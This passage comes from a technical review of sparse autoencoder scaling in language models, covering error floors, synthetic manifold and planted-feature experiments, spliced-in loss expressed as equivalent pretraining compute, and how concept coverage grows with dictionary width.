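The exponent is so low because no direction recurs in Gaussian noise, so a wider dictionary helps only by offering more combinations of latents. By a standard result in information theory, the best code with R bits leaves a squared error proportional to 2^(−2R/d) on Gaussian data with d dimensions. With 32 active latents and 768 dimensions, doubling the width adds 32 bits, one per active latent, which multiplies the error by 2^(−64/768), or about 0.944. That corresponds to an exponent of 0.083, about twice what the trained SAEs achieved. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, the ideal exponent at k = 32 would be only 0.016.

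Noise mixed with structure would bend a power law. In this invented example, the error from features falls with GPT-2 small's exponent and the error from noise falls with an exponent of 0.04:

| Width | Error from features | Error from noise | Total error | Slope at this width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^15 | 0.280 | 0.200 | 0.480 | 0.17 |
| 2^18 | 0.163 | 0.184 | 0.347 | 0.14 |
| 2^21 | 0.095 | 0.169 | 0.264 | 0.12 |
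| 2^24 | 0.055 | 0.156 | 0.211 | 0.10 |

The total error has no floor, because both parts keep shrinking. But a power law with a floor of 0.128 fits the first three widths exactly and predicts 0.213 for the fourth, almost the same as the true value. In real activations, features would also take up most of the 32 active latents, so the error from noise would fall even more slowly than in the Gaussian experiment and look even more like a constant.

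### Loss curves for single manifolds

The number of latents a common feature manifold absorbs depends on how its loss falls as it gets more of them. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* measures this relationship on artificial shapes. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained each SAE on points from a single shape, for 12,000 steps with 2,048 points per step. They used ReLU SAEs with an L1 coefficient of 0.1 and JumpReLU SAEs with a different sparsity penalty.

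The first experiments used hollow spheres, on which every point is at distance 1 from the center. On a circle, the loss leveled off after dozens of latents. On spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. Between 100 and 10,000 latents, it fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.05, or by about 21% in total.

That exponent describes the total loss, including the sparsity penalty, which stays above zero because reconstructing a point at distance 1 requires latent activations that add up to about 1, however wide the dictionary is. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1, the loss cannot fall below 0.0975, which is the loss when one latent points straight at the point with an activation of 0.95. The slope of 0.05 does not account for this minimum, so the part of the loss that extra latents can remove falls faster than 0.05 suggests. Extending the same slope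 to tens of millions of latents would therefore overstate how many latents a hollow sphere absorbs.

When the points also varied in intensity, with distances from the center between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead leveled off at about two latents per dimension for both ReLU and JumpReLU. This corresponds to one latent for each direction along each axis, or about 16 for an eight-dimensional manifold.

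This plateau is Michaud, Gorton and McGrath's main argument against runaway tiling, in which a few common manifolds absorb most of a wide dictionary. If the gain stops at 16 latents per manifold, the SAE does better to use the rest for rarer features. Even 10,000 such manifolds would take only 160,000 latents, less than 1% of the widest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. The assumption about intensity is also plausible, since a concept can be more or less strongly present, and earlier work found such variation in the multi-dimensional features of language models.

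The result describes the solutions that training found, and Dorrell's analysis suggests that better ones exist. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath are also unsure what happens with rippled manifolds, which are low-dimensional surfaces that bend through many other dimensions. In that case, two latents per dimension could add up to a large number.

They also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Tiles on the same manifold should have similar directions, but few latents had a very close neighbor. In some SAEs, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.97. This test works well for circles and other low-dimensional shapes, but it can miss tiling in higher dimensions. If 10,000 latents lay at random on a sphere in eight-dimensional space, a typical latent's nearest neighbor would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.94.

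### Varying dimension and curvature separately

In the Gemma models, layers with a higher intrinsic dimension also tend to have more curvature, so the layer fits cannot fully separate the two. Zaher and colleagues built 150 manifolds in which they vary independently. Each point has the form

x = Uz + (a/√256) × Σ v_j cos(w_j · z + φ_j), summed over j = 1 to 256

Here z is a list of d random numbers between −1 and 1. The matrix U maps z to a point on a flat d-dimensional sheet in a 128-dimensional space. The sum adds 256 random waves that bend the sheet, and a sets their size. Zaher and colleagues drew d from 4 to 16 and a from about 0.3 to 5. For 13 flat controls, they set a to zero.

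They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on every manifold, at widths of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. Each training step used fresh points, and every width had the same stopping rule, so differences in training budget do not affect the comparison as they do in Gemma Scope. For each manifold they recorded how fast the error fell with width and how much error remained at 4,096 latents. This table gives the share of the variation between manifolds (R²) that each property explains:

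| | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error falls with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at 4,096 latents | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The regressions use the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions. With six or fewer, 32 active latents can cover all the flat directions and directions of bending, so curvature does not limit the reconstruction.

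Dimension largely determines how fast the error falls as width increases, and curvature is the main influence on the error at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed the flat controls almost perfectly, with a normalized MSE below 0.00002. These controls are easy because a flat sheet with up to 16 dimensions needs at most 32 latents, with no more than 16 active at once.

Zaher and colleagues use the error at 4,096 latents as a proxy for the floor but do not treat the two as equal. The same table could arise without a floor. If the error with n latents were A × n^(−α), where curvature sets A and dimension sets α, then curvature would strongly affect the error at any fixed width, and dimension would affect it too. The error would still approach zero as dictionaries widened. One would expect such a power law if latents covered a curved surface evenly.

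Part of curvature's effect on the error also comes from the experimental design. An SAE that learned only the flat sheet and ignored the waves would have an error of at most the waves' share of the variance. For d = 10, that share is roughly 1% at a = 0.3 and 80% at a = 5. SAEs would therefore have low errors on the least curved manifolds even if they could not represent curves.

### Mixtures of manifolds

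Each SAE in the experiments above was trained on one shape, but a language model's activation combines many features. Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, six of each of eight types, including circles, spheres, tori and Möbius strips. Each data point was a sum of points from a few manifolds, plus noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents at different values of k, then tested how well each manifold could be reconstructed using only as many latents as the number of dimensions it spans, such as two for a circle.

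These compact reconstructions were best near k = 4 and worse at lower or higher k. At lower k, different parts of a manifold used unrelated latents, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering. At higher k, many redundant latents were active at each point and individual latents became less specific, which they call dilution. For a dictionary of a given width, k alone can therefore determine whether a manifold is represented compactly or in fragments.

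The Llama 3.1 8B SAEs in the same study resembled the dilution case, needing many more latents than a manifold has dimensions. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, the company behind the study, gives the example of a temperature manifold, where one latent is active for cold weather and another for extreme heat.

This fits poorly with the idea that SAEs stop at two latents per dimension once intensity varies, since intensity probably varies in Llama's features too. But dilution alone does not imply runaway tiling, in which the number of latents per manifold keeps growing with width. The synthetic mixture is also less crowded than a real model. If each shape occupies its usual one to three dimensions, all 48 need about 120 of the 128 available dimensions.

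### Counting planted features

When the planted features are single directions, researchers can count how many of them an SAE finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 active at once on average. They gave the SAEs the correct settings, 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

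In the first test, all features were equally common. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK SAEs recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, although they explained about 67% of the variance. JumpReLU SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input separately, did about as badly. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the fixed k in TopK leaves training less room to settle on other solutions.

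In the second test, feature frequencies ranged from about one in 16 samples to three in a million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

The frequencies make it possible to calculate how much variance the recovered features could explain. Since every feature has the same distribution of strengths, a feature's share of all occurrences is roughly its share of the variance:

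| Most frequent features included | Share of all feature occurrences |
|---|---|
| 8% | 55% |
| 25% | 92% |
| 43% | 98.6% |
| 75% | 99.9% |

An ideal SAE could explain more than 90% of the variance while missing three quarters of the features. Above that level, recovering many more features would barely change the reconstruction error.

The table also helps explain the TopK SAE's error. Its recovered features make up nearly 99% of occurrences, but it explained only 71% of the variance. Each activation is exactly a sparse sum of planted directions, so all of the variance is explainable in principle. Missing features can account for only about one of the 29 unexplained percentage points. The rest must come from imprecise directions or from an encoder that picks the wrong latents or strengths. For example, a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its feature misses 36% of that feature's variance.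 Large errors can therefore remain even when the activations fit the SAE's assumptions.

In the other three designs, the recovered features make up only 50–59% of occurrences, so at least 12 points of explained variance came from latents that match no planted feature. Explaining variance this way is easier in a space with few dimensions. By a rough estimate, a perfect search for the best 20 of 3,200 random directions could reconstruct any 100-dimensional vector with an error of about 5%. With 32 of 32,768 latents in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the error would be nearly 50%, so a real SAE at that sparsity is much less able to reconstruct activations without finding their structure.

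*SynthSAEBench* uses a larger and more realistic design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Some features are correlated, and 10,880 features form trees in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, because SAEs trained on language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

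Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used F1, which combines precision and recall, to score how well each latent detects its closest planted feature. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, scored about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels scored 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contain information that the SAEs did not extract.

Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same number of features into fewer dimensions, the other designs explained less variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more and its recovery got worse. They conclude that its more flexible encoder exploits accidental overlaps between features. Stronger correlations between features also generally raised explained variance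 and slightly lowered F1.

Explained variance is still informative in some comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench data at k = 20 and k = 100, and measured the average similarity between true and learned features:

| Design | Explained variance, k = 20 | Feature similarity, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Feature similarity, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
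| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The two measures rank the eight SAEs almost identically. Matryoshka comes last here, although it had the best recovery in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's runs. The two teams used different recovery scores, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave Matryoshka SAEs a modified auxiliary loss that reduces dead latents. These differences may explain the reversal. The ranking of designs is uncertain until someone runs both recipes with the same score.

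None of these experiments with planted directions varied the dictionary width, so they don't show how the number of recovered features grows with width. They do show that explained variance is an unreliable guide to that number. A sweep over width looks feasible, since the SynthSAEBench generator can produce 100 million samples with a million planted features in about four hours on one GPU.

### From synthetic data to language models

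Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test, because SAEs that fail on data built to fit the linear representation hypothesis are unlikely to work on real models, where the hypothesis may not hold. This argument works only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other ways.

Korznikov and colleagues' data may well be harder than SynthSAEBench's. They argue that more realistic data would only increase the difficulty, because their features lack the correlations found in real networks, but their features are also unusually crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature's closest neighbor has a cosine similarity of about 0.35. In SynthSAEBench it is about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is similar to the value for a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

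Success on synthetic data may not carry over to real activations. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests, TopK SAEs recovered features far better than the other designs. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, however, SAEs with some weights frozen at or near random values remained competitive with fully trained ones on standard evaluations, for TopK as well as the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage came from the simplified setup.

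Synthetic experiments also depend on quantities that are unknown for real models, such as the number of features, how often they occur and how strongly they overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that real networks may contain phenomena that nobody has thought to simulate. Changing one assumption can reverse a result. For example, SAEs stopped tiling a sphere when the points varied in intensity. Researchers could check that assumption on real activations by measuring how much intensity varies along manifolds already found, such as those for dates and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B.

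## Running the model on its reconstruction: loss as equivalent pretraining compute

Reconstruction error gives every direction in an activation equal weight, but the subject model may rely heavily on some directions and barely use others. A reconstruction that misses 20% of the variance could therefore change the model's predictions less than one that misses 2%. The spliced-in loss reflects this difference because it is the subject model's loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace one layer's activations.

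### Splicing in the reconstruction

The loss on a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A model with an average loss of 2.00 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 13.5%. If splicing raises the loss to 2.13, that probability falls to about 11.9%.

The model has some loss even with a perfect reconstruction, so most studies subtract that loss and report the increase, called the delta loss. Gao and colleagues also measure the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole probability distribution over next tokens before and after the splice. The KL divergence is never negative, but the delta loss can be negative on a token if the reconstruction happens to make the correct prediction more likely.

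An increase of 0.13 nats is hard to judge by itself. Language model loss falls slowly with scale, so a small difference can separate a strong model from a much weaker one. Researchers usually report the fraction of loss recovered, which compares the increase with the increase from setting the activation to zero. By this measure, OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents recovers 98.2% of the loss on GPT-4.

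Gao and colleagues also compared the spliced-in loss with the losses of weaker models. GPT-4 running on the SAE's reconstructions predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's public announcement of the work, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), repeats the comparison and adds that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model may take billions or trillions of features.

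The two figures differ so much because zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the earlier layers computed, including which token the model is reading. Lieberum and colleagues point out that removing the output of one attention or feed-forward layer hurts the model far less, because each layer adds only a small part of the residual stream. The same delta loss therefore gives a lower fraction recovered at a feed-forward output than in the residual stream.

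### Converting extra loss into compute

The conversion needs a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. Researchers fit a curve of loss against compute to these models and find the compute at which the curve equals the spliced-in loss.

As an invented example, suppose that the loss of a model family is

L = 1.5 + 0.5 × C^(−0.1)

where C is pretraining compute as a fraction of the subject model's. The subject model has C = 1 and a loss of 2.00. Solving for C gives

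C = ((L − 1.5) / 0.5)^(−10)

A spliced-in loss of 2.13 gives 1.26^(−10), or about 0.10, so the splice costs the equivalent of 90% of the pretraining compute. The table adds the fraction of loss recovered, assuming that zeroing the activation gives a loss of 12:

| Spliced-in loss | Fraction of loss recovered | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 99.9% | 82% |
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 39% |
| 2.13 | 98.7% | 10% |
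| 2.29 | 97.1% | 1% |
| 2.50 | 95.0% | 0.1% |

Between the first and last rows, the fraction recovered falls by five percentage points and the equivalent compute falls by a factor of more than 800. Equivalent compute is so sensitive to loss because the pretraining curve is nearly flat in this region, where ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 0.1 nats.

### From reconstruction error to extra loss

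For SAEs that differ only in width, Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between normalized MSE and both the delta loss and the KL divergence:

delta loss = c × MSE^p

They measured this on GPT-2 small at an L0 of 128. Their GPT-4 results were consistent with it, but they are less confident in them. An exponent p near 1 would be natural, because for small errors the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the activation. It would also fit Engels and colleagues' finding that adding back part of an SAE's error improves predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

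If the power law holds at every width, a floor in reconstruction error implies a floor in delta loss. At k = 32, the GPT-4 width law gives an error of 0.299 at 16.8 million latents and a floor of 0.199. With p = 1, an infinitely wide dictionary would remove only a third of the delta loss at 16.8 million latents. In the invented family, the delta loss would fall from 0.13 to 0.087 nats, and the equivalent compute would rise from 10% to about 20%. With p = 2, the equivalent compute would reach about 34%. A large gap would remain in both cases if the fitted floor is real, but if the error instead keeps falling slowly with width, the delta loss should too.

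The relationship does not carry over between SAEs that differ in other ways:

- **Activation function.** At the same MSE, TopK SAEs have a lower delta loss than ReLU, Gated and ProLU SAEs. TopK's advantage is larger in delta loss than in MSE.
- **Sparsity at test time.** Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE at one value of k and ran it at larger ones. Well above the training value, the MSE got substantially worse, with a smaller effect on the model's predictions.
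- **Layer.** In GPT-2 small, the delta loss rises with every later layer, even at the last two layers, where the normalized MSE improves.
- **Token position.** The first token of a text is the easiest to reconstruct in GPT-2 small, but in most layers splicing does the most damage there. Later tokens use its unusually long activation as a resting place for attention when nothing else in the text is relevant. A small relative error in it can therefore affect the whole text.
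- **Type of text.** Lieberum and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to reconstruct activations from the chat version. The delta loss was almost as low as with SAEs trained on the chat version, although the reconstruction error compared less favorably. They speculate that chat training adds some new features with little influence on next-token prediction.

A lower MSE is thus good evidence of a lower delta loss within one width sweep, and weaker evidence when comparing designs or layers.

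### Wider dictionaries in later suites

In both Gemma Scope suites, wider SAEs had a lower delta loss at the same sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues compared residual-stream SAEs with 16,384 to about 524,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind compared residual-stream SAEs on Gemma 3 1B and also found that a higher L0 lowered the delta loss. Neither greater width nor higher L0 had much effect on how well a language model could explain the latents. Both loss measurements used 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens.

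The results are less clear-cut for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at every layer, with target L0 values of 80 and 160. Averaged over layers, the higher L0 generally lowered the delta loss but barely changed the explained variance, so this is another case where a difference in the model's predictions barely shows up in the reconstruction error.

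For attention outputs, He and colleagues found that the wider SAEs recovered the model's performance less consistently across layers than the narrower ones. At layer 2, the wider SAE also explained relatively little variance. They suggest that the extra latents split attention features into smaller and less consistent pieces. The cause could instead be training, because they used the same learning rate for both widths, while the 1/√n rule from OpenAI's sweeps would halve the rate for a dictionary four times as wide. If the wider SAEs were poorly trained, these results are weak evidence about what extra latents can do.

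None of these suites includes a scaling law fitted to the delta loss. Their results support the direction of the trend but don't give a width exponent to compare with the one for reconstruction error.

### Lowering the loss without adding latents

An SAE can also be trained directly to preserve the subject model's predictions. In end-to-end training, each step runs the subject model with and without the reconstruction and adjusts the SAE to reduce the KL divergence between the two output distributions. This requires gradients through the later layers of the subject model, so it takes much more compute than training on stored activations.

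In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) compared ordinary TopK and end-to-end SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, using 18,432 latents and k = 64. The ordinary TopK SAE took 59 hours to reach a spliced-in loss of 2.60 and did not reach 2.59 within 2 billion tokens. The end-to-end SAE reached 2.60 in 37 hours and 2.57 in 243 hours, so the last 0.03 nats took more than five times as long as all the earlier improvement.

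Fine-tuning briefly with an end-to-end loss gets most of the benefit of full end-to-end training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction error, then switched to a mixture of KL divergence and squared error for the last 25 million tokens. This cut the delta loss by 20 to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at k = 40, 80 and 160, but did worse at k = 20. In the invented model family, a cut of that size would raise the equivalent compute from 10% to between 15% and 29% without adding latents.

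The correction seems simple. A rank-2 update to the SAE's weights gave more than half of the improvement, and combining fine-tuning with other corrections gave almost no further improvement. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a source of extra loss that is easy to remove. If so, part of the delta loss in a width sweep comes from the training objective rather than from missing features.

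Chen and colleagues kept the SAE fixed and trained a small set of extra weights in the subject model. With Gemma Scope SAEs, this reduced the delta loss by 30 to 55%, leaving loss increases of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. Adapting only the layer right after the SAE gave 88% of the gain from adapting all later layers. Because the SAE was fixed, the lower loss cannot come from additional features in its dictionary. The adapted model also differs slightly from the model the researcher set out to explain.

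SAEs with similar spliced-in losses can also have different latents. Karvonen found that SAEs trained end to end matched fine-tuned SAEs on loss but did notably worse on several SAEBench tests of whether latents isolate known concepts. End-to-end training may find directions that help reproduce the model's output but don't match separate concepts. Alternatively, the model's real features may be more entangled than those tests assume.

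### What the compute figure depends on

The conversion depends on the shape of the pretraining curve. In a second invented family, with L = 2 × C^(−0.05), the full-size model also has a loss of 2.00, but a rise to 2.13 corresponds to 28% of the compute instead of 10%. A training recipe that reached every loss with half the compute would not change the percentage, since it would halve the compute for both losses.

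The same delta loss also corresponds to a larger proportional drop in pretraining compute when the subject model is larger. In the first invented family, a model with ten times the compute of the original subject model has a loss of 1.90. Adding 0.13 nats raises its loss to that of a model with 5.9% of its compute, compared with 10% for the original subject model. An SAE on a larger model would therefore need a smaller delta loss to keep the same score.

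Few researchers can do the conversion. OpenAI could use its GPT-4 series, but most open models come in only a few sizes that differ in training data and method. Gao and colleagues also give the 10% figure without the pretraining curve it is based on, so outsiders cannot recalculate it or estimate its uncertainty.

The increase in loss also depends on the layer and the location within it. In both Gemma Scope suites, splicing into the residual stream raised the loss more than splicing into attention or feed-forward outputs, although the reconstruction error was about the same. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this is because all later layers read from the residual stream. On Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found the highest delta loss at attention outputs. Part of the disagreement may be because the attention activations were taken before the final linear transformation in Gemma and after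 it in Qwen. The 10% figure was measured at one layer, five sixths of the way through GPT-4.

The equivalent-compute estimate also comes from contexts of only 64 tokens, and it could well be lower on long documents, since later tokens are harder to reconstruct. It may also vary with the kind of text. The Gemma Scope SAEs raised the loss least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. Lieberum and colleagues think this is because the SAEs' training text was mostly English. Averaging the loss over all text can hide an SAE's failure on one language.

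Nor does the average show which abilities the model has lost. Chen and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 2 with and without an SAE on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with standard errors of at most 0.5:

| Subject model | MMLU, original | MMLU, with SAE | HellaSwag, original | HellaSwag, with SAE |
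|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3 | 44.2 | 55.0 | 50.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 64.2 | 61.2 | 58.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1 | 70.9 | 65.3 | 61.0 |

Guessing gives 25% on both tests. The 27B model lost about 3% of its above-chance score on MMLU and 11% on HellaSwag, while the 2B model lost 21% and 14%. The damage to one test therefore does not reliably predict the damage to another. For GPT-4, it would be useful to give the same tests to the spliced model and to a model trained with a tenth of the compute, because models with equal loss may not fail on the same questions.

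All of these figures come from replacing a single layer. Tracing a computation through a model requires replacing several layers at once, which compounds the errors. Chen and colleagues spliced SAEs with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 50 into Llama 3.1 8B. The loss was 3.55 nats with three SAEs, almost 10 with five, and 7.83 with seven. The loss with five was worse than that of a model that ignores context and predicts tokens from their overall frequency. The set of five included layer 30 and the set of seven stopped at layer 28, so the loss depends on which layers researchers replace as well as how many. Adapting the subject model's weights cut the loss with seven SAEs to 2.78 nats.

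## Which known concepts get a latent at each width

Reconstruction error and spliced-in loss average over everything in the activations, so neither shows whether a dictionary has a latent for a particular concept. Researchers can check this directly by listing concepts in advance and looking for each one in dictionaries of several widths. The results depend on which concepts they list and what they count as a match.

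### How Anthropic matched concepts to latents

Templeton and colleagues ran such a check on their three Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents with the highest activations on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to. A human rater counted the concept as found if an explanation identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing about the latent. For example, an explanation about mid-20th-century physicists barely passed if it used the wording "especially" Feynman, but failed with "such as" Feynman.

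A latent that matches a concept may also activate on unrelated text. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on an online forum, gives the Golden Gate Bridge latent as an example. By Anthropic's own ratings, the text is usually irrelevant to the bridge when this latent is active, and the label fits only the strongest activations, which the critique puts at under 10% of the total. The method can also miss a latent that ranks sixth or has a vague explanation.

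### Frequency and the number of alive latents

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs (roughly 19 of 32) in their widest SAE. Coverage rose with width across their three SAEs.

How often a concept appears in text largely determines whether it gets a latent. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training data almost always had one, and rarely mentioned elements did not. To measure this, Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They picked single-word names with few other meanings and a wide range of frequencies, then counted each name in text similar to the SAE's training data.

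The count is rough because it comes from searching for the name with a space on either side. It includes the verb "lead" with the metal and misses names followed by a comma.

In each SAE, the chance that a concept had a latent rose with its frequency along an S-shaped curve (with frequency on a logarithmic axis). The chance reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents:

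| Width | Alive latents | Frequency at which half the concepts have a latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1.03 million | slightly under 1 in 1.03 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 2.7 million | slightly under 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 11.7 million | slightly under 1 in 11.7 million tokens |

The threshold was similar in all four categories. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. Rescaling by nominal width instead would put the widest SAE's threshold too low by a factor of almost three. They speculate that the pattern is related to Zipf's law, which corresponds to α = 0 in the theories that derive the width exponent from feature frequencies.

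The cause of this pattern is less clear. The SAEs' training text was very similar to the text used to pretrain Sonnet, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. A rare concept's latent could be missing because the SAE's training data had too few examples or because Sonnet represents the concept only weakly. More SAE training data would help only in the first case.

*Position* (2025), a paper on whether separate SAE training runs learn the same features, also found that the link between how often a feature occurs and how reproducibly SAEs learn it was stronger in larger dictionaries.

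### The price of a concept ten times rarer

Because the curves line up after rescaling, a concept that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many alive latents for the same chance of being found. Nominal width must also grow tenfold if the share of dead latents stays constant, and by more if that share rises. In the Claude 3 Sonnet series, reaching ten times the narrowest SAE's number of alive latents takes about 27 times its nominal width, estimated by interpolating between the two wider SAEs.

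Templeton and colleagues also estimate how the training data must grow for an SAE to learn rarer features. If the SAE has to see a feature a fixed number of times to learn it, then learning a feature that occurs about once in N tokens takes a number of training tokens proportional to N.

They don't give the number of tokens used for the Claude SAEs, but Gao and colleagues trained their widest GPT-4 SAE on 40 billion tokens and ended with about 15.6 million alive latents. If the same threshold applied there, a concept at the threshold would have appeared about 2,600 times during training. Using that figure, the requirements are:

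| Frequency of the concept | Alive latents | Training tokens | SAE training compute, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million tokens | 10 million | 26 billion | 1 |
| 1 in 100 million tokens | 100 million | 260 billion | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion tokens | 1 billion | 2.6 trillion | 10,000 |

Compute grows with the square of the rarity because both the width and the number of tokens grow. The token counts could easily be off by a factor of a few. Nobody has tested the threshold on the GPT-4 dictionary, which had not converged, and Anthropic's runs on small transformers used about 6,250 tokens per latent. The counts could also be too high, since OpenAI's n^0.65 rule for convergence implies only 4.5 times as many tokens for ten times the width, although the error can converge before the rarest latents are well trained.

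### Probes for 61 tasks

Gao and colleagues used another kind of list, 61 yes-or-no classification tasks for which they thought a good dictionary should have a latent. Some tasks are to identify the language of a European Parliament passage, the topic of a news story, or whether a person is an athlete. Others involve particular phrases, such as "prime factors", or base64 text.

For each task, they fitted a small classifier, called a probe, to every latent separately. A probe turns the latent's value z_i, taken before the TopK step, into a probability σ(w·z_i + b), where σ is the logistic function. They fitted w and b to the task's labels y and kept the best latent:

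task loss = min over i, w, b of E[−y log σ(w·z_i + b) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w·z_i + b))]

The probe loss is the average over the 61 tasks. A probe that always outputs a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.693, and a perfect probe has a loss of zero.

On GPT-2 small, the probe loss generally improved as the number of latents grew. As k grew, the loss improved and then got worse, including at k = 512, where the SAEs learn dense solutions. TopK SAEs generally beat ReLU SAEs, and both did substantially better than the individual coordinates of the residual stream. On GPT-4, the SAEs also beat the best single coordinates, which gave an average loss of 0.600, not much better than guessing.

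Part of the improvement with width could come from having more latents to choose from. The best of 100,000 random directions will usually predict a label better than the best of 1,000, even if none of them represents the concept. The residual stream baseline doesn't control for this, because the stream has far fewer coordinates than the SAE has latents.

However, the GPT-4 probe loss also improved during training, when the number of latents was fixed, so having more latents to choose from cannot explain all the gains. In the 16-million-latent SAE, latents that did well on the tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion of the 40 billion training tokens.

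Gao and colleagues call the metric "quite noisy" and note that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Many of the tasks also involve common properties of text, such as language or topic. By the frequency rule, even a narrow dictionary should have latents for these. The probes may therefore measure how cleanly latents represent common concepts more than how many rare concepts the dictionary covers.

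A later test with fewer tasks did not reproduce the steady gain. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of the best single latent on eight datasets, using GPT-2 small SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents. The effect of width varied by dataset. They trained every SAE on 300 million tokens, so the widest had 1/128 as much data per latent as the narrowest, which may have hurt its performance.

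*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares SAE latents with human labels on photographs. In a set of bird pictures, the SAE learned no latent for purple underparts, which very few of the birds had. The effect of width depended partly on the SAE design. With embeddings from the vision model DINOv2, the match score for BatchTopK SAEs peaked at 512 latents and then fell, while the score for TopK SAEs broadly rose up to 2,048.

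### Old latents that split and latents that are new

A wider dictionary can use its extra latents for concepts that the narrower one missed, or to split concepts that the narrower one already had. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs did both. One latent for San Francisco in the narrowest SAE became two in the middle SAE and eleven in the widest. The two wider SAEs also had a group of latents about earthquakes, while the narrowest had no similar latents nearby.

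The number of San Francisco latents grew 11-fold, while the number of alive latents in the dictionary grew about 11.4-fold. If every concept in the narrowest SAE had split at that rate, almost no latents would have been left for new concepts. But San Francisco is a single example that Anthropic picked for display, so it is weak evidence about the average concept.

Leask and colleagues tried to measure the balance between new and already represented information in a wider SAE's latents with a method they call stitching. They take one latent from the wider SAE and add its output to a narrower SAE's reconstruction. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE missed, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the narrower SAE already represented that information, and the combined reconstruction counts it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and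 it can replace similar latents in the narrower SAE.

Testing every combination of latents would take too much compute, so each latent in the wider SAE was compared with the most similar decoder direction in the narrower one. On GPT-2 small, latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error when added to the narrower SAE, so they were classified as novel. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, the threshold was 0.4.

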